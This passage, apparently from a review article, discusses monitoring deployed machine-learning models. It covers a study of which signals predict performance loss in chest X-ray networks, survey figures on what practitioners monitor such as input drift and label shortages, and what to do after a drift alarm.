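They measured harm as the rise in the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, and tested which signals could predict it. Predictions based on the change in the network's average predicted probabilities were the most accurate. They were off by 0.007 on average, compared with 0.015 for a guess based on the average harm from other alterations. Neither measure of the network's internal numbers was significantly better than that guess.

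The ranking of the signals depended on how harm was defined. For losses in AUC, a measure based on the internal numbers did best, and the change in average probabilities did worse than the simple guess. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of deterioration it wants to detect before choosing a signal.

The two networks had average AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the study's own quality standard of 0.75. Badea and colleagues kept them but limited their own claims to what the monitors measure. Two other networks that met a separate standard gave the same result for changes that do not affect the outputs. Because all the alterations were artificial and the true diagnoses stayed the same, the experiment can't show how these signals respond when patients with similar X-rays begin to have different diseases. It does support Kore and colleagues' recommendation to recheck a model's performance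 after an alarm about the data.

### What practitioners monitor

Many teams monitor a model's inputs because they have no current outcomes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 academic papers and 36 other publications, such as company blogs and white papers. Changes in the input data made up 18% of everything monitored in the academic papers and 26% in the others. Model performance was also among the most common targets in both groups.

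The shortage of labels made up 8% of the reasons for monitoring in the non-academic publications and 3% in the academic ones. One explanation Naveed and colleagues give is that academic papers often assume labels are available. Few publications of either kind set out to solve the problem. Monitoring with few or no labels made up 3.3% of the stated goals.

The usual tools for monitoring inputs compare old and new distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test appears in 19 of the 136 publications as a way to detect data drift. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every such test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in operation. Leest and colleagues describe changes in inputs as only weakly correlated with losses in performance.

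Input alarms can still help locate a problem. Leest and colleagues recommend repairing the software when the cause is a recording fault, and considering retraining or recalibration when the population has changed. For a medical model, Badea and colleagues suggest checking the equipment and image processing after an alarm about internal numbers. They suggest that an alarm tied to harm may justify human review or a return to an earlier version.
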